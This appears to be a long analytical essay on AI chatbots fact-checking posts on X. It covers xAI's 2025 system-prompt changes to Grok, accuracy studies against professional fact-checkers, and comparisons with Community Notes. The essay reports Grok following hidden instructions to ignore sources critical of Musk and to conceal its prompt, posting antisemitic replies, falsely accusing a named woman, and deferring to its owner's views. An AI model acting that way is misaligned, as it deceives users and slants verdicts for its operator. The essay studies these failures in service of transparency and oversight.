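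If the thread is only about whether murders rose last year, the 10% figure is enough to answer it. Bringing up the mayor's whole term would then amount to defending the mayor, and the critic could fairly complain. The reply should include context when it bears on the disputed claim and the assistant would also add it for the other side. An operator can test the second condition by asking the same question from the other side and comparing the replies.

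This still leaves room for judgement. The critic might say that murders fell everywhere, so the mayor deserves no credit, and the supporter might reply that nearby cities did worse. Grok should not offer a view on causes unprompted, because the three figures don't establish any. If it can't tell what the thread is about, it should answer the literal question and add that the figures don't show whether the mayor's policies made a difference.

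Grok can answer the request for anti-vaccine campaigners who died of COVID-19 with names it has verified, but it should add that individual deaths can't show how much a vaccine reduces the risk of dying, and link to research that can. Someone who asks for the names of people who died soon after a vaccination should get the same caveat and link. If the research heavily favours one side, Grok shouldn't soften the findings to look balanced.

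## xAI's changes to Grok's instructions in 2025: pressure from the owner

A user who dislikes one of Grok's answers can argue with it in the thread, but Elon Musk can have xAI rewrite Grok's instructions, which changes the answer for everyone. In 2025 he publicly complained about Grok several times, and some changes to its system prompt followed. xAI said employees had made other changes without permission.

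One of these changes came to light days after xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025. Grok had been naming Musk as the biggest spreader of misinformation on X. On 23 February, users reported that its prompt now told it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee who had come from OpenAI made the change without asking anyone, that Musk was not involved, and that xAI removed the line as soon as people pointed it out (quoted in Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*).

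Babuschkin thought this showed the value of openness, because users had been able to read the prompt. But the prompt also told Grok never to display it, as the technology news site The Decoder noted in *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025). Babuschkin said that line was only meant to stop Grok from pasting the prompt into replies by accident.

By 13 April, Grok had stopped naming Musk or Trump and instead said that the biggest spreader of misinformation was hard to identify. The Decoder got the same answer from two versions of Grok however it phrased the question, and suspected that xAI had deliberately changed the model's behaviour. That seems likely, though nobody has shown how. The new answer may be better, because "biggest" could mean whoever posts the most falsehoods or whoever reaches the most people. But if Grok gives such cautious answers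 only when the question embarrasses Musk, the change still favours him. Asking Grok who spreads the most misinformation on a rival network would be a good way to test this.

In May Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a debunked conspiracy theory that Musk has promoted, in replies to people who had asked about other things. A member of staff had added a warning on the subject to the system prompt without approval, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. xAI responded by publishing its prompts on GitHub and promising to keep them up to date, as Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) recounts. (The institute is a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety.)

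### July 2025

In June Grok told a user that violence by right-wing Americans "tends to be more deadly", a claim that several studies support. Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. On 4 July he announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly", according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

Two new instructions appeared in Grok's published prompt at about that time. One was to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased", followed by "No need to repeat this to the user." The other was not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. By Tuesday Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". It also claimed to recognise a woman in a screenshot, tagged an X account as hers and accused her of celebrating the deaths of white children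 in the Texas floods.

Willison at first suspected the two published lines. xAI blamed three others, missing from its published prompts. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and the others instructed it to reflect the tone of the post and to reply like a human and be engaging. xAI concluded that these lines had led Grok to put engagement ahead of its values and to reinforce views already in the thread, including hate speech. An assistant with those instructions can hardly settle an argument fairly, because its answer depends on who posted before it.

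The prompt was probably only part of the cause. Willison quotes the programmer Ian Bicking, who argued that xAI must already have been laxer about safety, because a small prompt change would not push other companies' models into Nazism.

Grok 4, which xAI released that same week, had a different problem. When users asked the chat assistant for its opinion on Israel and the Palestinians, they could see it searching X for Musk's posts before it answered. According to The Decoder, it did the same for abortion and the First Amendment but not for the best type of mango, and nothing in its system prompt told it to consult Musk. xAI said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2025) that the model reasoned that it had no opinions of its own but had been made by xAI, so it looked up what xAI or Musk had said. xAI then told Grok to draw its answers from "independent analysis" and "not from any stated beliefs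 of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI".

People noticed this because the chat assistant displays its searches. When users tag the @grok bot, its reply shows only the answer, so the same behavior would have been much harder to notice there.

### The New York Times test of 41 questions

In *How Elon Musk is Remaking Grok in His Image*, The New York Times measured how xAI's prompt changes affected Grok's answers. Its reporters took 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, and put them to Grok through xAI's developer interface, using xAI's system prompts from different times. If the underlying model stayed the same, this was a good way to isolate the effect of the prompt, and much better than comparing old posts on X, where the questions and threads also differ.

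One question was whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016. With the prompt of 16 May, Grok said that it couldn't answer "without neutral statistics". With the prompt of 6 July, it said that "the left has been associated with more violent incidents". The first answer left out existing studies. The second was about incidents, whereas the answer Musk had objected to in June was about deaths. One side can commit more attacks while the other kills more people, so Grok should have given both figures, with a source for each.

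According to The Decoder, by 11 July Grok's answers had moved to the right on more than half of the 41 questions (at least 21), especially those about government and the economy, but still leaned left on abortion and discrimination. heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative* reports that Grok's answers on social issues moved left. If the other 20 answers didn't change, the overall shift was large, but if they all moved left, the changes nearly cancelled out.

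Grok's answers to social questions also varied. On 8 July it said that there were "potentially infinite" genders, and three days later it called that idea "subjective fluff" and said there were two. On 15 July xAI restored Grok's permission to make "politically incorrect" claims, which it had withdrawn after the Hitler posts. Someone who asked Grok the same political question several times that month could have got different answers without any new evidence to explain them.

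The reporters also tested a version of Grok that xAI sells to businesses without these instructions. Its answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini. This is the best evidence that the slant came from xAI's instructions rather than from the model's training. Musk's supporters could reply that ChatGPT and Gemini are themselves biased, and the test doesn't show whether they are. It also provides little evidence about accuracy, because many of the survey questions are about opinions, and an opinion can shift to the political right without becoming false.

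Some of the changes were clearly linked to Musk. When a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, it answered misinformation and disinformation. Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, a favourite concern of his, according to the public radio station WUSF (2025). Neither answer could be fact-checked as true or false, but everyone who asked got the new one and had no reason to think that the owner had chosen it.

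### The case for distrusting the media

xAI's view is that established media are biased, so an assistant that repeats them is not neutral, however respectable they look. In its safety framework, xAI (2025) describes wanting to build "truth-seeking" tools that help people sort through "inaccurate or biased materials". It also presents Grok's public replies as a form of transparency, because anyone on X can see them and complain.

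Both points have some merit. News organisations often repeat one another, so ten articles may rest on a single source. Official accounts can also be wrong, as the government's early account of Alex Pretti's death was. And researchers could study Grok's errors about the airport video only because the replies were public.

However, Grok could be sceptical without the July instruction. In May xAI had told it not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media, which is sound advice. In July xAI told it to assume that the media's viewpoints are biased, when Grok ought to check whether they are. xAI also singled out the media, although government statements, posts on X and Musk's own posts are at least as likely to be slanted. And because xAI told Grok that it needn't mention the assumption, readers could not allow for it.

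Critics thought the change swapped one bias for another. In *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) describes a user's report that Grok said electing more Democrats "would be detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Lucas Hansen of the nonprofit CivAI told him that the July prompt was more aggressive than earlier ones and echoed Musk's own move to the right. Quiroz-Gutierrez added that it was unclear whether Musk was driving the changes.

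Grok's instructions may not explain all of its slant. A scientist quoted in Scientific American's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points* said that Grok made misleading claims about climate change roughly 10% of the time, unlike the other major models. This was partly because Grok draws on posts from X, where climate denial is common. An owner who also runs the platform can therefore influence the assistant without editing its prompt, by changing which posts people write and see there.

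### Grok against Musk in public

Grok has not become a mouthpiece for Musk. Soon after the February instruction became public, Grok replied to Fortune, "Yes, Elon Musk amplifies disinformation." It also relies on established media, even when its answers are wrong. It cited CNN and the Times of Israel when it misidentified Ahmed al Ahmed in December 2025, and linked to NBC News when it gave the wrong location for the Minab video in March 2026. An assistant that had learned to dismiss the mainstream press would not have cited it as proof.

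*Grok Calls Out Elon Musk for Chumming Around With an Actual Nazi* (Landymore, 2026) describes a more recent case. On 8 November 2026, Musk replied to a meme against "white guilt" that, according to Landymore, played down the Atlantic slave trade. He asked Grok whether the meme's claims were true, and Grok called them "mostly accurate". Another user then asked whether Musk was replying to a Nazi account. Grok said yes, quoted several of the account's posts praising Nazis, and added that Musk had replied to the account and reposted it before.

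So xAI doesn't block all criticism of its owner, even in a thread he is taking part in. That is weaker evidence of independence than it looks, because journalists write about the replies that embarrass Musk and ignore most of those that agree with him. The user's question was also easy, since the account's own posts answered it. If Landymore describes the verdict on the meme fairly, it is more worrying. To find out whether Musk's involvement affected that verdict, somebody would have to submit the same meme from other accounts and compare the answers.

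### The companies' written rules

xAI publishes prompts but no detailed specification of how Grok should behave, according to Future of Life Institute. When the institute collected its evidence, up to June 2026, xAI had last updated its prompt repository in December 2025. The company's clearest rule on independence is the July 2025 line about Musk's stated beliefs, which it wrote for Grok 4. In its framework, xAI adds that it instructs its models not to deceive users. It also sets a limit for releasing a model: the model must lie less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares what a model says when asked neutrally with what it says under pressure to lie. That is a very low bar for an assistant that passes judgement on other people's claims.

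OpenAI's Model Spec, a public rulebook of about 28,000 words, goes further. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that truthfulness and objectivity are defaults, which only an explicit instruction can override. The Spec also tells models to express uncertainty. OpenAI promises never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. But it doesn't publish its system prompts, so outsiders can't check whether it keeps that promise. The promise also doesn't cover bots that other companies build on OpenAI's models.

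OpenAI argues that requiring users to ask explicitly for a different factual stance keeps the change visible. That works in a private chat, where the person who gave the instruction reads the answer. In a public thread, a user could ask for a one-sided answer and share a screenshot that leaves out the request. An AI asked to settle a dispute in public should treat objectivity as a rule that nobody in the thread can override.

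Anthropic's constitution for Claude, rewritten in January 2026, relies more on judgement than on strict rules. Under it, Claude should be even-handed on political topics, give balanced information and generally not volunteer opinions. That guidance would rule out the reply about electing Democrats. It is less useful in a factual dispute where the evidence favours one side, and there the constitution's standards of honesty matter more.

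Only xAI's prompt for the @grok bot is plainly written for public threads. xAI blamed the bot's July replies on some of the prompt's advice about how to behave in those threads, such as matching the tone of the post. OpenAI's rules rank instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. The person who wrote a disputed post is none of these, though the AI's ruling may matter most to them.

### What published prompts can catch

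The events of 2025 are a fair test of whether publishing prompts restrains an AI's owner. The table is based on the assumption that xAI had published every line of the prompts in use.

| Change in Grok's answers in 2025 | Likely cause | Would the full prompt have exposed it? |
|---|---|---|
| February: ignored sources critical of Musk and Trump | Instruction | Yes |
| April: stopped naming Musk as a top spreader of misinformation | Unknown | Only if the cause was an instruction |
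| May: brought up "white genocide" | Instruction | Yes |
| July: posted antisemitic replies | Instructions, and perhaps training | The wording, but not its effect |
| July: searched for Musk's views | The model's own reasoning | No |

Publishing prompts is therefore worthwhile, but it works best against crude interference. It may also encourage an owner to change the AI's behavior through training instead, which leaves no instructions for outsiders to read.

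The published text must also be complete and current. Willison suggested in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that xAI's repository should update automatically whenever the company starts using a new prompt. This would take little work and would have prevented the gap in July.

A change log makes it easier to see what a company altered. Anthropic publishes dated prompts for its Claude apps, and Willison turned them into a version history to compare two models line by line. The published text omits the descriptions of Claude's tools, which would matter for an AI that checks claims in public because they affect how it searches. xAI's GitHub repository also records each change of wording, but readers have to guess at the reasons. The log should record who asked for a change and which answers prompted it. If Musk's complaint about political violence led to the July lines, users deserved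 to know that when they read Grok's next answer on the subject.

Neither a repository nor a log proves that the published prompt is the one in use. Chan, in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, suggests hardware-signed attestation. A secure chip in the server computes a hash of the software and prompt the server has loaded. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character of the text. The chip signs the hash with a key that the operator can't copy. Anyone can then compute the hash of the published prompt and compare it with the signed one.

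Chan notes that this might slow the system down. It would also need careful design for the @grok bot, because part of the input changes with every question. The chip would have to cover both the fixed instructions and the software that adds the rest. Otherwise an operator could publish a harmless prompt and add "ignore sources critical of Musk" at a later step. Even then, attestation would prove only that the bot was using the published text, so the July lines on media bias would have passed.

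European regulators may see more than the public does. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice must include the system prompt in their reports on the most powerful models, according to GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*. xAI has signed that chapter. But the reported prompt may not be the one that the bot on X uses, and a report to a regulator doesn't help someone reading a thread. Outside testing can find behavior that no prompt would show, such as Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions.

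### When the dispute involves the owner

A judge with a personal interest in a case steps aside. If Grok did the same with claims by or about Musk, Musk would benefit, because Grok would still check his opponents' posts but not his own. The February instruction had a similar effect, since it removed evidence against Musk and Trump but left the evidence against everybody else.

It would be better for Grok to rule as usual, with some extra precautions. It should disclose its connection to Musk and link to evidence from outside his companies. It can use Musk's posts to show what he said, but not to show that he was right. It should also give the same verdict as if someone else had made the claim. Testers can check this by changing the name.

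Grok's answer in November 2026 could have read:

> Elon Musk, whose company runs this account, replied to @VladTheInflator on 8 November 2026. @VladTheInflator has posted that being called a Nazi "feels like a compliment" (link). Musk has replied to @VladTheInflator before (link), but his replies don't show whether he had seen that post.

This is fairer to Musk than a simple "yes", which could lead readers to conclude that he knew what the account stood for. It is also harder for him to dismiss, because people can follow the links.

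A rule in the prompt can't stop Musk from changing the prompt. xAI would have to give somebody else the final say over changes that affect disputes he is involved in, and discourage him from overruling that person, for example by publishing their objections. Musk could still challenge a verdict as any user should be able to, by supplying evidence that Grok hasn't considered.

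## Grok and Perplexity against professional fact-checkers: accuracy and effect on belief

Grok's verdicts could be wrong even without Musk's influence. One way to measure their accuracy is to compare them with professional fact-checkers' ratings. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) did this in *@Grok Is This True?*, released in February 2026. They released a revised version with two more authors, *Fact-checking using AI*, that September. According to Wack and Warren, the revised version covers 1,555,275 English-language requests to Grok and Perplexity on X between February and September 2025.

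In the February version, fact-checking made up 7.6% of all interactions with Grok and Perplexity. Bobek and colleagues classed 17.8% of prompts to Grok as verification. The total number of fact-checking requests therefore depends a good deal on what qualifies as one, and 1.56 million may be too low.

In a summary of the February version, Rand, a professor at Cornell University, writes that Republicans were 59% more likely to use Grok and Democrats 16% more likely to use Perplexity. Republicans were also about twice as likely to have their posts questioned, and both bots rated Republicans' posts false more often. This suggests that Grok's ratings don't simply favour the people who use it most. It doesn't prove that Republicans post more falsehoods, because a post entered the data only if somebody tagged a bot under it.

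### Agreement with professionals

For the September version, three hired fact-checkers rated 188 posts. Grok 3's verdict matched a fact-checker's 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers matched one another 59.3% of the time. With so few posts, each figure has a margin of error of about 7 points, so the 1.4-point difference is too small to show that the fact-checkers agreed with one another more often than Grok 3 agreed with them.

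In the February version, which covered 100 posts, Grok matched a fact-checker 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers matched one another 64.0% of the time. The gap between Grok's rate and the fact-checkers' rate later shrank from 9.5 percentage points to 1.4. Grok's improvement accounts for only 3.4 points of that change, and the other 4.7 came from fact-checkers agreeing with one another less.

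When experts disagree this often, even a perfect AI would get a mediocre score. Suppose that every post has one correct rating out of three (true, false or mixed), and that each fact-checker gives it with probability *a* and otherwise picks one of the two wrong ratings at random. Two fact-checkers then agree with probability

*a*² + (1 − *a*)²/2.

This equals 0.593 when *a* is about 0.75. An AI that gives the correct rating with probability *b* agrees with a fact-checker with probability

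*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)/2,

which equals 0.579 when *b* is about 0.73. On these assumptions Grok is right nearly as often as a single fact-checker, and an AI that was always right would still agree with a fact-checker only 75% of the time.

The calculation assumes that the fact-checkers make their mistakes independently. If they all rely on the same faulty news report, they will make the same mistake, and so will an AI that relies on it. Someone who shares xAI's view of the media could therefore dismiss high agreement as shared bias. Comparing verdicts with facts that came out later would answer that objection, but it takes much longer.

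Agreement rates also count every disagreement equally. An assistant that rates some exaggerated posts true instead of mixed can score the same as one that rates as many accurate posts false, although the second error does far more damage. The posts on which all three fact-checkers agree are a better test, since Grok is probably wrong if it contradicts all of them. Matching one person's rating also isn't the same as matching a newsroom's fact-check, which an editor usually reviews before publication.

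### When the two bots disagree

In the February version, Grok and Perplexity agreed on 52.6% of the posts both rated. One rated the post true and the other rated it false in 13.6% of cases, and they disagreed more mildly on the remaining 33.8%.

At least one bot must be wrong in each outright contradiction, so the two bots' average error rate on these posts was at least 6.8%. It was probably much higher, because both can make the same mistake. The contradictions also help users get the verdict they want. A user who dislikes one bot's "true" or "false" can tag the other, and will get the opposite answer at least one time in seven.

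Wack and Warren made a similar comparison with questions from early 2026, using Perplexity's search model instead of its bot on X. Among claims that Perplexity could resolve, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones, and so contradicted about 16% and 20% of them, respectively. The contradiction rate in the 2025 data, excluding milder disagreements, was 13.6 / (52.6 + 13.6), or about 21%. The samples differ too much to show a trend, but the two systems evidently still contradict each other on a substantial share of what people ask.

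### Why Grok did better through the developer interface

Grok agreed with fact-checkers more often when the researchers questioned it through xAI's developer interface. Rand says Grok 4 agreed with them 64% of the time, the same rate at which the fact-checkers agreed with one another in the February version.

Several differences could explain this. The model may have been newer, since Wack and Warren attribute the September figure to Grok 3. The bot on X also follows its own instructions and has to find the disputed claim in a thread, whereas a researcher can submit the post alone and ask for a rating.

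Timing may matter even more. If a researcher submits the same post months later, a model with web search may find a fact-check that didn't exist when the user asked. In that case, 64% overstates how well the same system would do in a live thread. Chance may also have contributed, because the margin of error on 100 posts is about 10 points. To find the cause, someone would have to send new posts to both versions at the same time and then add the bot's instructions to the developer version.

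The developer interface doesn't always give better answers. Full Fact got misinformation from Gemini models through that interface, and Google replied that the claims "were consistently debunked" on the Gemini website. So a good score for one version of an assistant is weak evidence about another.

### What the answers do to people's beliefs

Renault and his co-authors also ran an experiment with 1,592 Americans. Seeing an AI's fact-check made participants' beliefs more accurate by about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. When the researchers disclosed which model had written the fact-check, Republicans and Democrats reacted differently to Grok but not to Perplexity.

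People seem to be reacting to Grok in particular, and probably to its owner, more than to AI in general. Chae and Tewksbury (2024), in *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking*, found in three experiments with 3,978 people that fact-checks still helped readers tell true from false when they knew AI had been involved.

Even an AI with an obvious political slant can persuade people on the other side. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) tested two chatbots built on GPT-5.1. One had a left-leaning persona and searched left-leaning outlets, and the other was its right-leaning counterpart. Across two studies, 705 Americans rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, asked a bot about each headline and then rated that headline again. The table shows the average change in trust.

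| Bot's verdict | True headlines, study 1 | True headlines, study 2 | False headlines, study 1 | False headlines, study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | +0.93 | +1.09 | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | −0.96 | −1.02 | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 | −0.49 | −0.66 |

In the first study, everyone used both bots, and the bot's politics made little difference. The main exception was true headlines that didn't suit the reader's side, which gained less trust when the bot also seemed politically distant from the reader. In the second study, people chose a bot, and 88.8% of liberals and 64.2% of conservatives picked the one on their own side.

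Worryingly, the table shows that calling a true headline false lowered trust in it about as much as calling it true would have raised it. In the first study, a bot that always said true or false would have had to judge more than about 51% of true headlines correctly to raise trust in them on average, since 0.96 / (0.93 + 0.96) = 0.51. These bots were right about 80 to 91% of the time, so they did much more good than harm. But He and colleagues had told them to cite fact-checking sites such as Snopes wherever possible, which helped them a lot.

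An answer of "unverifiable" also affected trust in headlines. It lowered trust in false headlines in both studies, but trust in true ones fell by 0.63 in the first study and rose slightly in the second. The first result supports the fear that an honest "I can't verify this" would reduce trust in a genuine photo from Minab, but the second does not. The bots' replies could run to 300 words, so these results may not carry over to a 75-word reply in the middle of an argument.

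In an earlier experiment, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) tested fact-checks written by a much worse AI, an early version of ChatGPT. They report the results in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*. According to PsyPost's *ChatGPT fact checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds*, participants saw 40 political headlines, half of them true, with ChatGPT's fact-checks, with the option of viewing them, with fact-checks by people, or with no fact-checks.

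ChatGPT identified most of the false headlines, but its fact-checks did not make people better overall at telling true headlines from false ones. When it wrongly called a true headline false, people believed the headline less. When it was unsure about a false headline, they believed it more, whereas a verdict of "unverifiable" lowered belief in the newer study. He and colleagues report that ChatGPT labelled only 15% of the true headlines true, far below the 51% needed according to their results. Today's models are much better, so the experiment is now mainly useful as a warning that people also follow inaccurate fact-checks.

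### Fifteen models and PolitiFact's archive

Much of the same team later tested whether newer models could fact-check claims unaided. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek to predict PolitiFact's verdicts on 6,137 claims. PolitiFact uses six labels, from "True" to "Pants on Fire".

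The researchers scored the models by macro F1. For each label, precision *P* is how often PolitiFact agrees when the model uses the label, and recall *R* is how often the model agrees when PolitiFact uses it. F1 is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), and macro F1 is the average F1 over the six labels. A perfect model scores 1, and one that picks labels at random scores at most about 0.17.

Standard models scored roughly 0.1 to 0.3, so some did no better than guessing. Versions trained to reason at length before answering did almost no better. Web search helped only moderately, even though PolitiFact's articles were on the web. Choosing among six labels seems harder than what a tagged assistant has to do, since people in a thread don't much care whether a claim is "Half True" or "Mostly True". In earlier work that the team cites, GPT-3 matched PolitiFact on nearly 70% of claims when researchers reduced the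 labels to true and false.

The team then built a database of summaries of PolitiFact's articles and gave each model the few that most resembled the claim. Scores rose by 233% on average, and GPT-4o reached 0.90. But each summary included PolitiFact's verdict, so a model mainly had to pick out the right article and repeat its conclusion. The result shows that an AI can apply an existing fact-check very well, but not that it could check a new claim, such as one about this morning's news, for which no article exists.

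That is still a valuable skill, because false claims recur. ASL19 found that Grok sometimes cited Factnameh during the Iran war, and an operator could make such citations more common by having the assistant search published fact-checks first.

DeVerna and colleagues also found that the models with web search cited sources with a strong liberal lean. They measured each site's lean by who had shared it on Twitter, which describes the site's audience rather than the accuracy of its articles. That lean still gives conservatives a reason to ask how the assistant chose its sources.

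None of the 15 models was Grok, and the newest dates from March 2025. Published comparisons with fact-checkers lag well behind the models, and models released in late 2026 would very probably score higher. More recent tests of other kinds are encouraging but mixed. For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the charity asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks in 2026. Fact-checkers marked the answers to 22 questions, some on contested subjects such as voter ID. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive questions. But some answers gave outdated figures as current, and some presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) was also fairly positive.

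### Do people lose the skill?

An accurate, persuasive assistant could still leave people worse at judging things for themselves. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 people for a month at the MIT Media Lab. In each session, participants judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or AI-generated, then discussed them with a GPT-4o chatbot that could search the web and tried to talk them out of wrong answers. Afterwards they judged new items alone.

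People were 21% more accurate on average when they had the chatbot's help. But by week 4, their accuracy on new items without it was 15.3% lower than at the start, mainly because they had become worse at spotting fakes. The researchers suspect that people came to depend on the AI.

That may be right, but the evidence is weak. Each person judged only four new items per session without help, and the main comparison is of the same people at the start and end of the month, so boredom could account for some of the decline. The researchers had also removed in advance the six items that the chatbot got wrong, so the 21% gain comes from using an AI that is nearly always right. The decline also matters less for the many people who tag Grok only once than for someone who tags it every day.

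The chatbot's design may matter too, since this one argued for an answer. A reply from a tagged chatbot that links to the earlier copy of a video at least shows readers how somebody could have found it, which a bare "false" does not.

### Whether an AI should take the role at all

Supporters point out that most of these questions would otherwise go unanswered. PolitiFact published about 25,000 fact-checks between 2007 and October 2024, and X users asked for more than 60 times as many in eight months. Many requests were about the same posts, but no newsroom could have kept up. Professionals also publish few "true" verdicts, whereas Grok, when it gives a clear verdict, judges about half of the doubted posts to be true. Caramancion found that people who correct others through Grok seem to attract less abuse.

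Professional fact-checkers also make mistakes. PolitiFact faulted Grokipedia, xAI's AI-written encyclopedia, for saying that physics is traditionally the first award presented at the Nobel ceremony. Caulfield argues in *We're not taking the fact-checking powers of AI seriously enough* that the statement was not a hallucination and that people underrate AI's ability to check facts. One dispute is weak evidence of professional error. The 59.3% agreement among hired fact-checkers is stronger evidence, and it suggests that an AI can make mistakes and still be as good as one professional working alone.

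Matthews, in *Pro-social media*, makes the more ambitious argument that AI could bring people's beliefs closer together. Personal algorithms show each user something different, whereas he thinks language models favour a shared picture of the facts. Rand is less hopeful and sees the beginnings of "different political tribes, different AI referees". The choices people made in He and colleagues' second study support Rand, as does the split between users of Grok and Perplexity.

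But people can use different bots and still end up with the same facts if the bots agree. A growing number of outright contradictions would divide them, so the 13.6% is a better figure to watch than which party uses which bot. Even if the verdicts matched, some people would resist a correct one because it came from Grok.

Fact-checkers worry about who controls the answers. Angie Holan, director of the International Fact-Checking Network, warned in an AFP report carried by The Sun Malaysia about biased answers after people change an assistant's instructions. xAI's changes to Grok in 2025 show that the concern is practical. The belief experiments make it more serious, because a slanted bot persuades people across party lines and a wrong verdict can move them as much as a right one. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe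 conspiracies* that AI can be about as good at talking people into a conspiracy theory as out of one. A biased assistant built into the platform also faces less competition than a biased newsroom, because many users will ask it first.

They also object that a chatbot's manner encourages people to trust it more than they should. The Indian fact-checking site Alt News, in *You know nothing, Grok*, notes that Grok almost always mimics the user's tone and language. When the site asked Grok whether people could depend on it, Grok answered that it was "not a fully dependable standalone source for fact-checking". A chatbot's description of its own reliability isn't good evidence, but this answer is more cautious than many of the verdicts Grok posts.

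AI assistants rely partly on fact-checkers to do the original work. The best scores in DeVerna and colleagues' test came from models reading what PolitiFact's reporters had written, and somebody at Factnameh had to trace a video before Grok could cite the result. *Fact-checking in the multipolar AI order* (2026) says the profession already faces a crisis of legitimacy. If people stop visiting fact-checkers' sites because Grok gives them the conclusion, the sites may lose the income and public support they need for further investigations. None of these experiments measured that effect, but it is the fact-checkers' best argument because it would apply even to an assistant that never made a mistake.

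The evidence favours letting an AI answer when a reliable check already exists and the AI can find and link to it, but not trusting an AI alone on a new video from a war. The 57.9% figure comes from a mixture of posts, so results on the hardest ones could be very poor. Similarly, Mantzarlis strongly advises against relying on Grok for a single verdict about fast-moving news or images of conflict, but thinks its assessments may be more right than wrong at scale.

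His publication, Indicator, also runs a public tracker of the posts that people most often ask Grok to check. The reasoning is that many people asking "is this true?" is a good sign of viral misinformation or a newsworthy claim, whatever Grok replies. Fact-checkers can use such a list to decide what to investigate first, and the assistant can then link to their findings when others ask.

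## Grok and Community Notes on the same posts

Grok can also point people to Community Notes, which X's users write and rate. X publishes all the notes and ratings, so researchers can compare the notes with Grok's answers about the same posts.

### How X decides which notes to show

Contributors rate each other's notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. In an early version of the programme, then called Birdwatch, 84% of a note's ratings had to be helpful. A large group could therefore get a note approved simply by voting for its own side. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the method that replaced this rule. It predicts each rating as

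*μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ · *f*ₙ.

Here *μ* is how generous raters are in general, and *i*ᵤ is how generous this rater is. The product *f*ᵤ · *f*ₙ measures how well the note's slant suits the rater's viewpoint, which the software infers from past ratings. The note is scored only on *i*ₙ, the helpfulness that the other terms don't explain.

Suppose 100 people rate a note. The 90 who lean one way all find it helpful, and the ten who lean the other way all reject it. A second note gets 80% approval from each side. Under the old rule, the first note passed with 90% approval and the second failed with 80%. A simplified version of the new method, with two opposite viewpoints and equally generous raters, gives each side's approval equal weight, so the first note averages 0.5 and the second 0.8. If *μ* is 0.5, the first note scores 0 and the second 0.3.

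Readers of a verdict from Grok have to trust one company's system, while readers of a note displayed on X also know that people who usually disagree with each other found it helpful. That gives even someone who distrusts X a reason to take the note seriously. But people on both sides can find a note helpful and be wrong. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found 97% of the notes it examined on COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate. Notes on a new video from a war may well be less accurate, because their writers have no research to draw on.

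Requiring agreement also lets either side block a note. Renée DiResta, who studies election rumours, gives an example in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026). Musk and several right-wing influencers spread claims that officials had rigged the count against Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles. The Associated Press and law enforcement disputed the claims, and both people and AI systems wrote notes, but none got enough agreement to appear. eNCA's *X Community Notes 'failed' to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports that the programme missed the vast majority of false claims about the midterms, including some that Musk promoted. A system that needs consensus works worst on the most disputed claims, which are also the ones people want someone to settle.

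### What people got from each

Wack and Warren began with 47,899 questions that users put to Grok in January and February 2026, in stock phrases such as "is this true". They kept the 29,294 posts that were still online and were not replies, because contributors rarely write notes on replies.

| | Grok | Community Notes |
|---|---|---|
| Posts with a recovered answer or a displayed note | 24,439 (83%) | 968 (3.3%) |
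| Median wait | 59 seconds after the question | 7.3 hours after the first question |
| Source | Named or linked in 30.4% of answers | Link required |
| Can publicly confirm a true post | Yes | No |
| Who approves the text | Nobody | Raters who usually disagree |

Excluding posts that it rated mixed (20.0%) or declined to rule on (2.1%), Grok judged 51.4% of posts true. Counting every question separately lowers this to 46.9%, because people asked more often about posts that Grok judged false. If Grok was right, about half of what people doubted was true.

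To check that, Wack and Warren gave 600 of the questioned posts to Perplexity's search model, which agreed with about four in five of Grok's clear verdicts. If we treat Perplexity as correct, the true share of questions is

0.469 × 0.842 + 0.531 × (1 − 0.798) = 0.502,

or 50.2%. The errors in the two directions nearly cancel out, so the overall share is more reliable than any single verdict.

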